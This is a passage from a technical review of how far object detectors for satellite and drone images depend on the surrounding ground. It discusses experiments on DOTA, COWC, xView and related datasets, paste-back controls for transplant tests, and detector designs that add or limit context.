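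The failure rate was 31.8 per cent on beaches, 18.2 per cent on rocks and 15.9 per cent in winter scenes, while offices and cities caused almost no failures. If the detector had relied on a seal's usual habitat, it should have failed more often in offices than on beaches. The researchers note that sand, rock and snow sometimes obscured the animals' features, and this camouflage seems a better explanation than a learned link between seals and ice.

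However, the low failure rate probably understates how much the detector depends on context. The team used only the 44 of 76 test images in which the detector had found seals with a confidence of at least 0.40, and context should matter most for the faint or doubtful animals that this rule excluded. The cut-outs also kept a border of about 3 pixels from the original scene. As a further check, the team replaced the seals with artificial ice or water. All detections disappeared in 36 of the 44 images, so in most cases the surroundings alone were not enough to produce a detection.

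Plain backgrounds, like the grey margins in COWC, may be an easier test than real ones. When Zlotnikov and colleagues put a single colour behind the objects in everyday photographs, their five trained detectors missed 13 per cent more objects on average, with results ranging from 3 per cent fewer misses to 43 per cent more. With smooth random noise as the background, the average increase was 32 per cent, still far below the 90 to 227 per cent they found with real scenes. The real-scene test used only photographs with one object and a selection of 30 classes, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Even so, a detector that works on blank backgrounds may still fail when the same object appears in an unfamiliar real scene.

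### When a car is only a few pixels long

At xView's GSD of 0.3 m, COWC's cars would be 12 to 24 pixels long and cover a quarter as many pixels as they do in COWC. Context should then help more, as in the earlier calculation with blurred aircraft. *Putting visual object recognition in context* (2019) measured this effect in everyday photographs by showing people and a network either the whole picture or only the box around an object. People identified the smallest objects correctly 14 per cent of the time from the box alone, and 4.7 times as often with the full picture. For the largest objects, they scored 67 per cent from the box and only 1.1 times that with the full picture. The full picture multiplied the network's scores by 2.5 for the smallest objects and 1.05 for the largest.

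When people saw the full picture, they were about 66 per cent accurate on the smallest objects, almost the same as their accuracy on the largest objects without it. The exact ratios may not hold for overhead images, where the surroundings and choice of classes differ. Even so, COWC's result at 15 cm is a poor guide to the value of context at 30 cm or more.

Van Etten (2018), in *You Only Look Twice*, tested how small the cars in COWC could appear before a detector missed them. The study downsampled the photographs to coarser GSDs, trained a separate detector at each of thirteen GSDs, and held out Utah for testing. Every car had a 3 m bounding box. Scores are F1, the usual F-measure, from 0 to 1.

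| GSD | Width of a car's box | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 m | 20 pixels | 0.92 |
| 0.30 m | 10 pixels | 0.90 |
| 0.60 m | 5 pixels | 0.87 |
| 3.0 m | 1 pixel | 0.27 |

A box 5 pixels wide contains only 25 pixels, so a car in it is little more than a light or dark blob. The detector may have used the road or neighbouring cars to tell the blob from a bush, or the blob's size and shape may have been enough. Van Etten did not vary the visible ground separately from the GSD, so the scores are consistent with either explanation.

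The score of 0.90 at 0.30 m also shows that the GSD alone need not make cars hard to find. Lam and colleagues reported an AP of about 0.4 for small cars at the same GSD, but AP is a different measure and theirs came from a different test. Van Etten accepted an IoU of 0.25, so a 10-pixel box could be 6 pixels too far to one side and still count as correct. Van Etten also used reduced aerial photographs, which are probably cleaner than satellite images at the same GSD.

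Ciolino and Maddox (2024), in *From Pixels to Planes*, ran a similar test on aircraft at simulated GSDs from 0.3 to 2.4 m. They conclude that accurate detection of most aircraft requires a GSD of 0.86 m or finer, particularly for wingspans under 20 m. A 20 m wingspan is about 23 pixels at that GSD, compared with the 5 pixels that sufficed for cars. A pixel limit found for cars should therefore not be assumed to apply to other classes, although the two studies used different standards for success and so don't show that aircraft are harder to detect.

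### Wider views of waste dumps and facilities

In *Illegal Waste Detection in Remote Sensing Images*, Gibellini, Fraternali and colleagues (2025) varied both GSD and the amount of visible ground. Their classifiers had to decide whether a tile of land in Lombardy, Italy, contained waste. They reasoned that context might help because a car in a car park is not waste but one abandoned in a forest is. They trained two networks, each with two sets of starting weights, at every combination of four GSDs and three tile widths, for 48 runs in all. Every positive tile had waste in its central 100 m, so cropping a tile never changed the correct answer.

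The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for the networks that started from weights learned on everyday photographs.

| GSD | Swin-T, 100 m | Swin-T, 150 m | Swin-T, 210 m | ResNet-50, 100 m | ResNet-50, 150 m | ResNet-50, 210 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 92.2 | 92.5 | 91.5 | 89.1 | 87.9 | 88.3 |
| 30 cm | 91.4 | 91.7 | 92.1 | 89.4 | 90.0 | 87.5 |
| 40 cm | 91.6 | 90.9 | 91.6 | 89.6 | 89.3 | 90.1 |
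| 50 cm | 90.8 | 91.0 | 91.6 | 90.1 | 90.5 | 89.1 |

At 50 cm, widening the tile from 100 to 210 m raised Swin-T's score by 0.8 points but lowered ResNet-50's by 1.0. Differences this small could easily come from chance variation between training runs, and there is no steady gain from a wider view as the images get coarser. But the narrowest tile is more than three times as wide as COWC's best window, so the experiment tests only the value of distant surroundings. The team also took its negative tiles from land near the dumps to keep the contexts similar, which would reduce any benefit from context, much as COWC's lookalikes do.

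The best of these classifiers also performed fairly well on 241 tiles from Attica in Greece, where the land is drier and browner, with an accuracy of 89.2 per cent compared with 95.0 per cent in Lombardy. About half of the Greek tiles contained waste, compared with a third of the Italian ones, so the mix of easy and hard cases may have changed along with the landscape.

A moderate margin worked best in a test on whole facilities, such as dams and amusement parks. In *Focusing on the Big Picture*, Gupta, Sestili and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on images with a median GSD of 2 m, varying how much ground they included around each labelled box. Accuracy peaked at a setting that would expand a square box by about three quarters of its width. Facilities may well need their surroundings more than cars do, since a dam is easier to tell from a bridge when the reservoir is in view.

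## Removing or changing the background of DOTA objects

The tests on cars and waste dumps varied how much of the ground around an object was shown to the network. Ford and colleagues, from Pennsylvania State University, New York University and the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, instead removed the background inside the object's bounding box. They wanted to know whether box labels teach a network to associate ships with water. If so, it might be worth paying more for outline labels, which follow the edge of the object and leave out the background.

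### Cutting objects out of their boxes

DOTA has only box labels, but a later dataset, iSAID, adds hand-drawn outlines for objects in the same images. Ford and colleagues used these outlines to make two chips of each object. One showed everything inside the upright box around the outline, and the other showed only the pixels inside the outline. Both chips were 128 pixels square, with black filling the remaining space. The team left out objects too big to fit and did not enlarge small ones.

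This involves little ground. For example, a hypothetical car 20 pixels long and 8 wide, lying at 45 degrees, has an upright box about 20 pixels on each side. The box holds 160 pixels of car and about 230 of ground, and the remaining 98 per cent of the chip is black.

The team trained classifiers on each kind of chip and tested them on objects from DOTA's validation images. All were small Swin transformers, networks that compare patches of an image within small windows and shift the windows between layers. The team trained each version three times, first on all 15 classes and then on a balanced set of the eight classes with more than 1,000 examples each. To get 10,000 training chips per class in the balanced set, the team discarded surplus small vehicles and repeated scarcer objects such as tennis courts. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

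| | Tested with background | Tested without background |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with background | All classes 88.2; balanced 64.3 | Not reported |
| Trained without background | All classes 81.2; balanced 49.7 | All classes 88.8; balanced 70.4 |

Training without background lowered accuracy on ordinary chips by 7.0 points for all classes and 14.6 points for the balanced set. Classifiers trained this way mistook more objects for storage tanks, which fill much of their chips. Ford and colleagues suspect that the classifiers treated the unfamiliar background as part of the object, which made small objects look large. They did well when the background was also removed from the test chips, which supports this explanation.

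The team concludes that training on cut-out objects does not help a classifier generalise. That conclusion is fair for ordinary DOTA chips, but the test images came from the same collection as the training images. Any misleading cues a classifier had learned from DOTA's backgrounds would therefore also have been present in the test. Cut-out training might still help in places where the ground looks different from DOTA's.

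### The missing measurement

The table has no result for classifiers trained on chips with background and tested on chips without it. This test would measure context reliance by how far accuracy falls from 88.2 per cent.

*Noise or Signal* reports all four results for everyday photographs in nine broad classes, such as dog, fish and vehicle.

| | Tested on whole pictures | Tested on cut-out objects |
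|---|---|---|
| Trained on whole pictures | 86.0 | 63.2 |
| Trained on cut-out objects | 54.6 | 84.2 |

A network trained and tested on cut-out objects reached 84.2 per cent, so the objects alone were nearly enough to learn the task. But the network trained on whole pictures lost almost 23 points when the background was removed. This loss could not be inferred from the other three results without the top-right one. The size of the loss also depends on the training data. A network trained on about four times as many pictures lost only 12 points, falling from 96.3 to 84.1 per cent. The missing DOTA figure could therefore be close to 88 per cent or far below it.

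Even if someone ran the test, the black fill could cause part of the drop in performance. Meivar and Avidan (2026), in *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, studied this problem in everyday photographs. They used ten image networks to search a collection of about 845,000 objects for a match of the same category. They always computed an object's description from the same region of the image, but varied how much of its surroundings they greyed out. With only the object visible, the networks kept between 28 and 67 per cent of the accuracy they had with the full picture. The grey fill had in effect become a new context, since when a search failed, the object's description had typically become closer to those of objects on plain backgrounds than to those of its own category.

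Accuracy fell most for small objects in this test. On average, the networks kept 20 per cent of their accuracy for the smallest third of objects and 80 per cent for the largest third. Part of the loss comes from the test's design, which compares greyed-out queries with a collection of ordinary pictures. Still, many DOTA vehicles are only a few pixels across, so blanking their surroundings could have a large effect that is hard to interpret.

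The DOTA results give a rough idea of how much a mismatch between training and test images can matter even when a classifier has not learned to rely on background. Classifiers trained on cut-out objects lost 7.6 points on all classes, and 20.7 on the balanced set, when the test chips included ground. Adding ground is not the same as removing it, but a similar drop in the empty cell, where classifiers would be trained with ground and tested without it, would be only weak evidence that they rely on background.

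### Common classes, outlines and the edge of the box

Small vehicles account for 250,816 of the 339,172 labels that Ford and colleagues list by class, or 74 per cent. If the test objects have a similar mix, a classifier that labelled every object a small vehicle would be about 74 per cent accurate. The team also reports mean class recall, the share of objects labelled correctly in each class, averaged over the classes. On ordinary chips, this was 44.9 per cent for classifiers trained with background and 29.8 per cent for those trained without it. This 15-point gap is about the same as in the balanced set, so the 7-point difference in overall accuracy understates the effect on rarer classes.

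The cut-out chips also show the exact outline of each object, because a person has separated it from the ground. A classifier might recognise an aircraft from its silhouette while learning little from the pixels inside. *Noise or Signal* suggests that silhouettes can be informative: networks reached 70.9 per cent when objects were blacked out in their own shapes, but 54.3 per cent when a black rectangle covered each object's whole box. Some of this difference may come from the ground between the outline and the box, which only the silhouette version shows. In an ordinary image, a detector has to find the object's edge itself, so the 88.8 per cent on cut-out DOTA objects probably overstates how useful their pixels are in practice.

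A bigger limitation is that the study excludes all ground outside the bounding box. Even the chips "with background" omit the runway beyond an aircraft's wingtips and the road ahead of a car, so the study cannot show whether a classifier would use a runway as evidence for an aircraft.

Background inside an object's bounding box can affect a detector differently from background outside it. *The Elephant in the Room* (Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos, 2018) describes a detector that labelled a partly hidden cat as a zebra. Blanking everything outside the box did not change the label. Blanking the background inside the box as well changed it to "cat", and then filling the area outside with random noise changed it to "dog". This is a single photograph, but it illustrates why removing only the background inside the box does not fully test the effect of background.

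### Outline labels and box labels

Ford and colleagues also trained two versions of Mask R-CNN, a detector that can predict an object's outline as well as its box, on larger pieces of DOTA images. They trained one with outline labels and the other with box labels. They resized each image to 1,125 pixels on a side and cut it into 25 chips. They scored both detectors only on their boxes, averaging over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, so that the quality of the outlines would not affect the scores.

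The mAP was 0.239 with outlines and 0.236 with boxes. When the team kept only small and large vehicles, both detectors scored 0.192. The largest class difference was on baseball diamonds, where outlines led by nearly 6 points, but the test set had only 36 diamonds. Someone buying labels to train this kind of detector would therefore have little reason to pay for outlines. But the resizing may have hidden a small benefit. A car 20 pixels long in a 4,000-pixel image would shrink to less than 6 pixels, leaving little shape to outline.

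These equal scores do not show how much either detector relied on context, because two detectors could score equally whether both relied heavily on runways or both ignored them. Both detectors used the same complete chips in training and testing, with every runway and quay in place. An outline label marks which pixels belong to the object, but the training does not penalise the network for using other pixels to choose the class. Mask R-CNN also predicts outlines and chooses the class in separate branches, and the class branch works on rectangular regions.

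### Changing only the surroundings

A more direct test changes the background and leaves the object alone. In *Contextual Adversarial Attack Against Aerial Detection in the Physical World*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) report that altering only the ground around model aircraft sharply lowered the confidence of detectors trained on DOTA. The detectors were therefore sensitive to pixels outside the aircraft. But the result does not show that they ordinarily use runways as a cue, because the researchers designed the altered ground to mislead detectors. A network may respond strongly to such a pattern without having learned to associate aircraft with concrete.

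Classifiers can do much worse on deliberately chosen backgrounds than on typical ones. In *Noise or Signal*, 87.5 per cent of objects had at least one real background that made a classifier name the background's class instead of the object's. On randomly chosen backgrounds, networks trained on the larger set of pictures recognised between 54 and 78 per cent of objects, depending on the network. The worst case is relevant when somebody is trying to fool a detector, but it is a poor guide to how often the detector will fail on ordinary roads and fields.

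Some detectors work well on objects in unusual surroundings. *Empirical Upper Bound, Error Diagnosis and Invariance Analysis of Modern Object Detectors* reports no dramatic failure when detectors looked for nine objects, including a bear, a train and a cake, pasted into 100 fashion photographs. In a related test, AP on plain white or noisy backgrounds rose for large objects but fell for small ones. Nine objects are too few to represent a dataset, and all of them can be large and distinctive in a photograph. A car in a satellite image is more like the small objects, for which AP fell.

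*R²-CNN* (2019), a study of a detector for large satellite images, also gives an overhead example. In images taken through heavy haze, the detector found one aircraft "in the wild" and another in flight, with confidence above 0.9. It gave an aircraft at an airport a confidence of only 0.83, which was below the threshold. An airfield is evidently not necessary for detection. But the researchers did not show the same aircraft against different backgrounds, and they attribute the detections partly to similar examples in the training set. A detector trained on aircraft in open country might rely less on runways than one trained mostly on airfields.

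### Moving the same aircraft

Comparing different images is not enough to isolate the effect of context. For example, in *Measuring the Impact of Scene Level Objects on Object Detection*, Vonder Haar, Elvira and colleagues (2024) tested an emergency-vehicle detector on several sets of 43 street-level photographs. It correctly detected 63 per cent of the vehicles in the ordinary set and 83 per cent in a set where every photograph included a building. They attribute the improvement largely to the buildings, but the vehicles also differed between the sets, and those near buildings may have been larger, clearer or less crowded.

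A transplant test avoids this problem by using the same object in every version of the image. Researchers cut out an aircraft, place it on its usual kind of ground and then on an unusual kind, and run an unchanged detector on both images. The aircraft should have the same pixel size, orientation and position within the chip in both, because a change in any of these could also affect the result.

Pasting can itself cause errors. When Rosenfeld and colleagues moved an elephant around a photograph of a living room, the detector missed it in some places and labeled it a chair in another. Detections also changed when the researchers copied an object to another place in its own photograph, so the unusual setting may not be the only cause. They suggest several causes besides context, including the sharp edges around the pasted object and the way it hides other things.

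A paste-back control measures the effect of editing. Researchers cut out the object and paste it back in its original place, using the same edge treatment, resizing and image compression as in the versions with a removed or changed background. If the detector now misses an object it had found before, the editing caused the miss.

The following results are invented, for 200 aircraft and one detector with a fixed confidence threshold.

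| Version of the image | Aircraft found | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 180 | 90% |
| Cut out and pasted back | 170 | 85% |
| Pasted onto another apron | 164 | 82% |
| Pasted onto a road | 120 | 60% |

The detector scores 30 points lower on the road images than on the original images. Pasting the aircraft back into its own image lowers the score by 5 points, and moving it to a different apron lowers it by another 3, perhaps because the light there does not quite match. The remaining 22 points are the effect of putting the aircraft on a road instead of an apron.

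Because the test uses the same aircraft each time, researchers can also count how many results change in each direction. Suppose the detector finds 50 aircraft on the apron but not on the road, and 6 on the road but not on the apron. The difference is 44 aircraft, or 22 points, and the usual 95 per cent interval for paired results runs from about 15 to 29 points. The interval would be wider if many of the aircraft came from the same few airfields, because those results would not be independent.

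Part of the 22-point difference could come from the road being a harder background, because its markings and shadows may obscure an aircraft's edges. Adding trucks to the test would help separate this effect from that of context, since trucks are usually found on roads. If the detector found 80 per cent of pasted trucks on the road and 70 per cent on the apron, background difficulty alone could not explain the results, because the road would not be harder for every object. If aircraft and trucks also benefited equally from their usual surroundings, which may not be true, that benefit would be (22 + 10) / 2 = 16 points, and the apron would be (22 − 10) / 2 = 6 points easier for both.

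The detector should also run on the empty aprons and roads before anyone pastes in an aircraft. If it already reports an aircraft on an empty patch of concrete, a detection there after the paste doesn't show that it recognized the pasted aircraft. Such false alarms are also direct evidence that the surroundings can trigger a detection without the object.

### Controls for pasted and generated scenes

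Uluirmak and Kurban (2026) give a working example of the paste-back idea in *Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement*. They built a collection of 25,624 images to test whether software can recognise faked backgrounds. When they pasted a person or object onto another scene, they also made an authentic version by pasting it onto a resampled copy of its own photograph. They used the same file format and compression for every version of a photograph.

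They used a different control for backgrounds made by an image generator. They passed the original photograph through the part of the generator that compresses and reconstructs images, then restored the original subject. This precaution is useful because a detector of AI-generated images flagged most of the authentic photographs that had gone through this kind of processing. Researchers who put aircraft in generated deserts would need a similar control, or they could mistake the effect of the generator's traces for the effect of sand.

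### Choosing unusual ground

The *ContextShift* benchmark by Zlotnikov and colleagues replaces a researcher's judgement of what is unusual with a measure of how often objects and scenes occur together. The measure is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI = log[P(object and scene) / (P(object) × P(scene))] / −log P(object and scene)

Here P is the share of images that contain the object, the scene or both. NPMI is zero if the two appear together as often as they would by chance. It approaches 1 if they nearly always appear together and −1 if they almost never do.

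Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 12 per cent of training images contain aircraft, 10 per cent show aprons and 8 per cent have both. By chance, both would appear in 1.2 per cent of images, so NPMI is 0.75. If 30 per cent of images show roads but 1 per cent have both a road and an aircraft, compared with the 3.6 per cent expected by chance, NPMI is −0.28. A score calculated from DOTA would reflect its makers' choice of sites, so it is the right measure for studying what a detector could have learned from the dataset.

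For each object, Zlotnikov and colleagues divide the range of NPMI scores into 30 levels and draw one background from each. They use backgrounds without detectable objects, so they can attribute a detection to the pasted object. They also check whether the detector produced any box with an IoU of at least 0.5, even if its confidence was as low as 0.01. This distinguishes objects whose confidence has fallen below the threshold from objects for which the detector proposed no suitable box. An analyst could recover only the low-confidence objects by lowering the threshold, which would also produce more false alarms.

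### Adapting the method to overhead images

Zlotnikov and colleagues hid the joins by trimming one pixel from the object's edge, softening the new edge, adjusting the object's brightness by up to 15 per cent to match the background, and blurring it slightly. They tried five versions of this process, from plain copying to heavy blending, and found the same general pattern in each. But they measured losses against the unedited photograph instead of one with the object pasted back in, so their comparisons between different backgrounds are more reliable than their total losses, which also include any effect of the editing.

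This treatment would damage small overhead objects. At a GSD of 0.3 m, a car might be 15 pixels long and 6 wide. Trimming one pixel from every side leaves 13 × 4 = 52 of its 90 pixels, a loss of 42 per cent, while an airliner 133 pixels long would hardly change. Brightness matching also alters the object, which the test is supposed to keep the same. An overhead version of the test would work better with backgrounds in similar light and little or no trimming.

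Shadows are another difficulty, because cutting an aircraft along its outline leaves its shadow behind. An aircraft pasted back into its original place still has the shadow beside it, but the same aircraft on a new apron or road does not. Some of the loss in the new scenes could therefore come from the missing shadow, and the paste-back control would not detect this. Moving the shadow with the aircraft would solve the problem only if the new ground were similar enough for the shadow to look natural. The comparison between a new apron and a road is less affected, because the shadow is missing from both.

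Objects seen from above are easier to move between images in one respect, because their size in the image does not depend on where they are in the scene. If two images have the same GSD, an object can be moved from one to the other without resizing. xView's images share a GSD, but its labels are boxes, so someone would have to draw the objects' outlines. iSAID provides outlines for DOTA objects, but the GSD is known for less than a third of DOTA's images.

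Transplant tests appear to be rare for overhead images. The drone experiment with Alaskan seals came close by moving the same animals onto many backgrounds, but those backgrounds were artificial. Zlotnikov and colleagues leave imagery other than everyday photographs to future work. A first test with aircraft would need little new labelling because Ford and colleagues list outlines for 6,022 planes.

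## Detectors built to use context, and training meant to limit it

Few researchers have measured how much an overhead detector relies on context by moving the same object between backgrounds. Many have built detectors to use more context, reasoning that a small, blurred object is hard to identify from its own pixels alone. A smaller group treats the surroundings as a source of error and tries to reduce their influence.

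### Comparing candidate objects

A two-stage detector first proposes regions that might contain objects, then classifies each region separately. In *Context-Aware Aerial Object Detection*, Ren, Xu and colleagues give an example of how this can go wrong: a detector called ReDet reported a ship on top of an aeroplane. They extended ReDet so that the candidates in an image, and the background, can influence one another before the final decision. The extended detector works in five steps:

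1. ReDet proposes regions and predicts a preliminary class, position, size and angle for each.
2. The network combines each region's image features with these predictions into a list of numbers, called a token.
3. The network also cuts the image into 139 patches, from the whole image down to pieces an eighth as wide. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, scores every patch against 36 descriptions of natural and built landscapes, such as forest, road and airport. Each patch becomes another token.
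4. A six-layer transformer updates every token with a weighted mixture of information from the others.
5. A second classifier turns the updated tokens into the final boxes and classes.

A long grey shape could be a barge or a lorry. If the candidates beside it look like cars and the surrounding patches match the description of a road, the updated token can favour the lorry.

The weights in step 4 depend on how alike two tokens are and on geometry, such as the difference in angle and the relative area of the two boxes. The network then multiplies each weight by a factor that falls with distance:

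factor = exp(−(ε × d)² / σ²), where ε = S / √(w × h) × exp(c)

Here d is the distance between two candidates, and w and h are the width and height of the one receiving information. S and σ are scale settings, and c, which lies between −1 and 1, measures how crowded the area is compared with the rest of the image. Large objects receive information from further away. In equally crowded areas, a neighbour 100 pixels from a car with a 20-pixel square box has the same factor as one 650 pixels from an airliner with a 130-pixel square box. Crowding can cut the range to 37 per cent of normal, and isolation can extend it to 2.7 times normal. The factor is zero for candidates that overlap heavily, because they are often duplicates of one object.

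The team measured the effect of each part on DOTA 1.5, using mAP at an IoU of 0.5.

| Version of the detector | mAP |
|---|---|
| ReDet alone | 66.86 |
| With region tokens | 69.02 |
| With background tokens as well | 70.96 |
| With the distance factor as well | 71.61 |
| With the geometric relations as well | 72.16 |

The background tokens added 1.94 points, which is this experiment's closest estimate of the background's contribution. But some of each gain could come from the large dataset CLIP was trained on, or from the bigger network, since the region tokens come with a six-layer transformer that ReDet lacks. Training the same network with background tokens from a different image could help check this, because it would remove the relevant context without changing the network's size.

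### Widening the field of view

Another approach changes the layers that extract features from the image. In *Large Selective Kernel Network for Remote Sensing Object Detection*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2023) argue that different objects need different amounts of context. Their network, LSKNet, can adjust how much it uses.

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, over its input. The kernel's width determines how much of the surroundings can affect each output value. Wide kernels need many parameters, so LSKNet uses a kernel 5 positions wide followed by one 7 wide that samples only every third position. Together they cover 5 + 3 × (7 − 1) = 23 positions. In the paper's example, this takes about 11,000 parameters instead of 40,000 for a single kernel of that width.

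The layer now has two versions of the features, one covering 5 positions around each point and the other covering 23. For each point, it calculates a weight between 0 and 1 for each version, combines the weighted versions, and uses the result to strengthen or weaken the original features. The network can therefore use wide surroundings at a bridge and narrow ones at a tennis court in the same image.

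Widening the kernels made little difference by itself. On DOTA 1.0, versions without the selection step scored 80.80, 80.94, 80.91 and 80.84 at widths of 11, 23, 29 and 39. Adding selection at a width of 23 raised the score to 81.31. The differences between widths are small enough to be chance variation between training runs. They don't show that context is useless, because even the narrowest version could use a large area of ground. The network stacks 13 of these layers, and three in a row with a width of 11 cover 31 positions, each summarising several pixels.

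The extended *LSKNet* study (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) includes a version with a width of only 5, which scored 80.19. This version also arranged its kernels differently and chose between them by feature channel instead of by location. A 23-wide version that also chose by channel scored 80.57, so width accounts for at most 0.4 points of the difference.

Replacing the whole feature extractor had a larger effect. In the same detector, the small version of LSKNet scored 81.31, while ResNet-18, an older network with more than twice as many parameters, scored 79.27. But VAN-B1, another network with wide kernels, scored 81.15, which is 0.33 points below an LSKNet of similar size. Most of the improvement over ResNet-18 therefore does not require an adjustable field of view, and some may come from other advances in network design.

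Li and colleagues also estimated how much context LSKNet uses for each class by dividing the area of the field of view it selects by the area of the labelled boxes. Bridges had the highest ratio and soccer fields the lowest. They explain that a bridge looks like any other road unless the water is in view, while a soccer field has distinctive lines. The ratio is a rough guide, because an image with one small bridge will score higher than an image full of large fields even if the network selects the same width in both. Comparing the weights on wide and narrow kernels avoids this problem, and it still put bridges above roundabouts and roundabouts above soccer fields. These measures show for which classes the network takes in wide surroundings. To find out whether its answer depends on those surroundings, researchers would have to replace the water and see whether the network still reports a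 bridge.

### Which classes gain

The table compares each design with a detector that lacks it. The first three score columns are for DOTA 1.5 and the last three are for DOTA 1.0. The teams trained their detectors differently, so the gains can't be compared between the two versions. Changes are calculated from unrounded scores.

| Class | ReDet | ReDet with context tokens | Change | Oriented R-CNN | Oriented R-CNN with LSKNet-S | Change |
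|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soccer field | 49.3 | 68.2 | +18.9 | 72.2 | 71.7 | −0.5 |
| Container crane | 11.5 | 28.9 | +17.3 | – | – | – |
| Helicopter | 63.3 | 73.9 | +10.5 | 74.1 | 76.5 | +2.4 |
| Ship | 80.9 | 88.5 | +7.5 | 88.8 | 88.7 | −0.2 |
| Harbour | 73.4 | 76.9 | +3.6 | 82.4 | 78.9 | −3.5 |
| Bridge | 51.9 | 54.3 | +2.4 | 61.1 | 63.1 | +2.0 |
| Roundabout | 72.0 | 73.1 | +1.1 | 70.8 | 69.6 | −1.2 |
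| Plane | 79.2 | 80.2 | +1.0 | 89.8 | 89.6 | −0.3 |
| Small vehicle | 52.4 | 52.8 | +0.4 | 79.7 | 82.2 | +2.5 |
| All classes | 66.9 | 72.2 | +5.3 | 80.9 | 81.6 | +0.8 |

Small vehicles gained almost nothing from the context tokens, though they should have gained most if context mainly helped detect small, ambiguous objects. Soccer fields, container cranes, helicopters and basketball courts account for two thirds of the total improvement. Part of the soccer-field gain may reflect ReDet's unusually low score on that class, since the older RoI Transformer had already reached 62.9. With LSKNet, small vehicles and bridges improved, but roundabouts got slightly worse, even though the researchers use them as an example of objects that need context.

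The context tokens raised mAP by 5.3 points on DOTA 1.5 but by only 1.4 on DOTA 1.0, which has the same images. The crane class added in DOTA 1.5 explains only part of the difference, because the average gain over the 15 shared classes was still 4.5 points. A gain in mAP also depends on the labels and on the original detector's weaknesses, so it is a poor measure of how informative a dataset's backgrounds are.

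Ren and colleagues report gains of 2.3 points on DOTA 2.0 and 3.2 points on DIOR-R, a collection of 23,463 images with 20 classes. The gain was 0.03 points on HRSC2016, a set of ship images. They suggest that these images contain few relations to exploit because most show fewer than four ships. ReDet also scored 90.5 on this set, which left little room for improvement.

The clearest sign that their detector uses context is how its detections are arranged. A measure of the separation between detected ships and small vehicles was 505 for ReDet and 845 for their detector. For ships and planes, it rose from about 1,000 to 1,865. Detected ships were also closer to harbours. In DOTA, this mostly means that the detector no longer reports ships on land. However, it might now be more likely to miss a boat on a trailer in a car park.

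False detections can also reinforce one another. This happened with several false ships in one of the team's test images, and the detector reported more false ships than ReDet had. An analyst should therefore not treat a row of ten detections as ten independent pieces of evidence.

### Tests on familiar datasets only

These results support the claim that context carries information within the benchmarks, though part of the gain may come from larger or better networks. They provide little evidence about performance in new places, because neither Ren and colleagues nor the two LSKNet papers report testing a trained detector on a region or dataset left out of its training. Other groups may have run such tests.

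The 2024 LSKNet study includes radar images of aircraft. With RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, LSKNet-S scored 62.4 and VAN-B1, the next best network, scored 60.3. Li and colleagues trained the detectors on 3,489 radar images and tested them on 879 from the same collection. The experiment shows that the design can learn from radar images, but it did not test whether a detector trained on photographs would work on them.

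Researchers continue to develop wide-view networks. *Poly Kernel Inception Network for Remote Sensing Detection* (2024) warns that large kernels bring in "considerable background noise" and combines kernels of several sizes with a separate module for distant context. *MKSNet* (2025) uses large kernels to help detect small objects, and *UFO-DETR* (2026) adopts LSKNet for tiny objects in drone images. *Dual-Strategy Improvement of YOLOv11n for Multi-Scale Object Detection in Remote Sensing Images* (2026) adds a large-kernel module that needs less computation to a lightweight detector, on the grounds that overhead objects are often hard to distinguish from complex backgrounds. In project notes copied on Ecosyste.ms, the LSKNet team claims a score of 82.75 on DOTA 1.0 for its later detector, Strip R-CNN. That is 0.9 points above the best LSKNet score, on a benchmark whose training and test images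 have similar backgrounds.

### Cropping away empty ground

Outline labels, training on several regions and domain adaptation could each reduce a detector's dependence on familiar surroundings. A simpler approach is to change how much background the detector receives during training. In *Tackling the Background Bias in Sparse Object Detection via Cropped Windows*, Varga and Zell cut each training image into 512-pixel tiles that overlapped by at least a quarter. They discarded the tiles without objects and trained on the rest along with the full images. At test time, the detector processed each full image in one pass, so the method did not slow detection.

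They tried the method on two sets of drone images, VisDrone (city traffic) and SeaDronesSee (swimmers and boats), and on DOTA 2.0. Every detector they tested improved on all three. On DOTA, the gains in mAP at an IoU of 0.5 ranged from 4.5 to 19.2 points, averaged over three training runs, though one detector's scores had a standard deviation of 7.5 points across runs.

Removing empty ground probably accounts for only part of these gains, because the method also gives the network more training images and repeats many objects in different crops. Varga and Zell compared the method with ordinary random cropping for their largest detector.

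| Training images | VisDrone | SeaDronesSee | DOTA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full images | 45.8 | 51.4 | 43.3 |
| Random crops | 52.5 | 46.7 | 50.7 |
| Tiles with objects, plus full images | 55.5 | 53.8 | 52.4 |

On DOTA, random cropping produced about four fifths of the improvement. It hurt performance on SeaDronesSee, perhaps because the crops removed useful surroundings or cut through objects.

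In an error analysis on VisDrone, the new method reduced missed and misclassified objects but slightly increased false alarms on background. This is a reasonable trade when objects are rare and the detector misses many of them. However, the method doesn't weaken the link between an object and its usual setting, and could even strengthen it, because discarding tiles without objects removes empty airfield aprons, which the search for xView's sites also tended to leave out. The full images still contain the empty aprons, which should limit the effect. Varga and Zell did not test their detectors in new regions or on changed backgrounds, so it is unknown whether the method changes how much a detector relies on context.

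### Separating objects from background inside the network

Mask pooling directly targets the link between objects and their surroundings. So far, the evidence for the method comes from street scenes photographed or simulated at car height, not from overhead images.

The idea grew out of experiments by Son, Almutairi and Kusari (2024) in *Quantifying Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection*. They took a detector trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of urban street photographs, and set its internal features for the road to zero. It missed more vehicles than when they did the same for the sky, and detection of small vehicles fell the most. In a simulated street, another detector found three of four vehicles in the ordinary image but only one after the researchers masked the road. These detectors were clearly sensitive to the road, but part of the effect may come from the unnatural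 blank area, especially since the road touches the vehicles and the sky usually does not.

Son, Almutairi and Kusari (2025), in *Mitigating Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection using Mask Pooling*, offer a causal explanation. In their account, the object's features F and the background's features B combine during training into an association A, and the detector's output Y depends on both F and A:

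P(Y, A, F, B) = P(Y | F, A) × P(A | F, B) × P(F) × P(B)

They want to intervene on A so that the output depends only on the object. They think the association arises partly in the network's pooling layers, which shrink the feature map by summarising each small block as a single number. Ordinary max pooling keeps each block's largest value, whether it comes from the object or the background.

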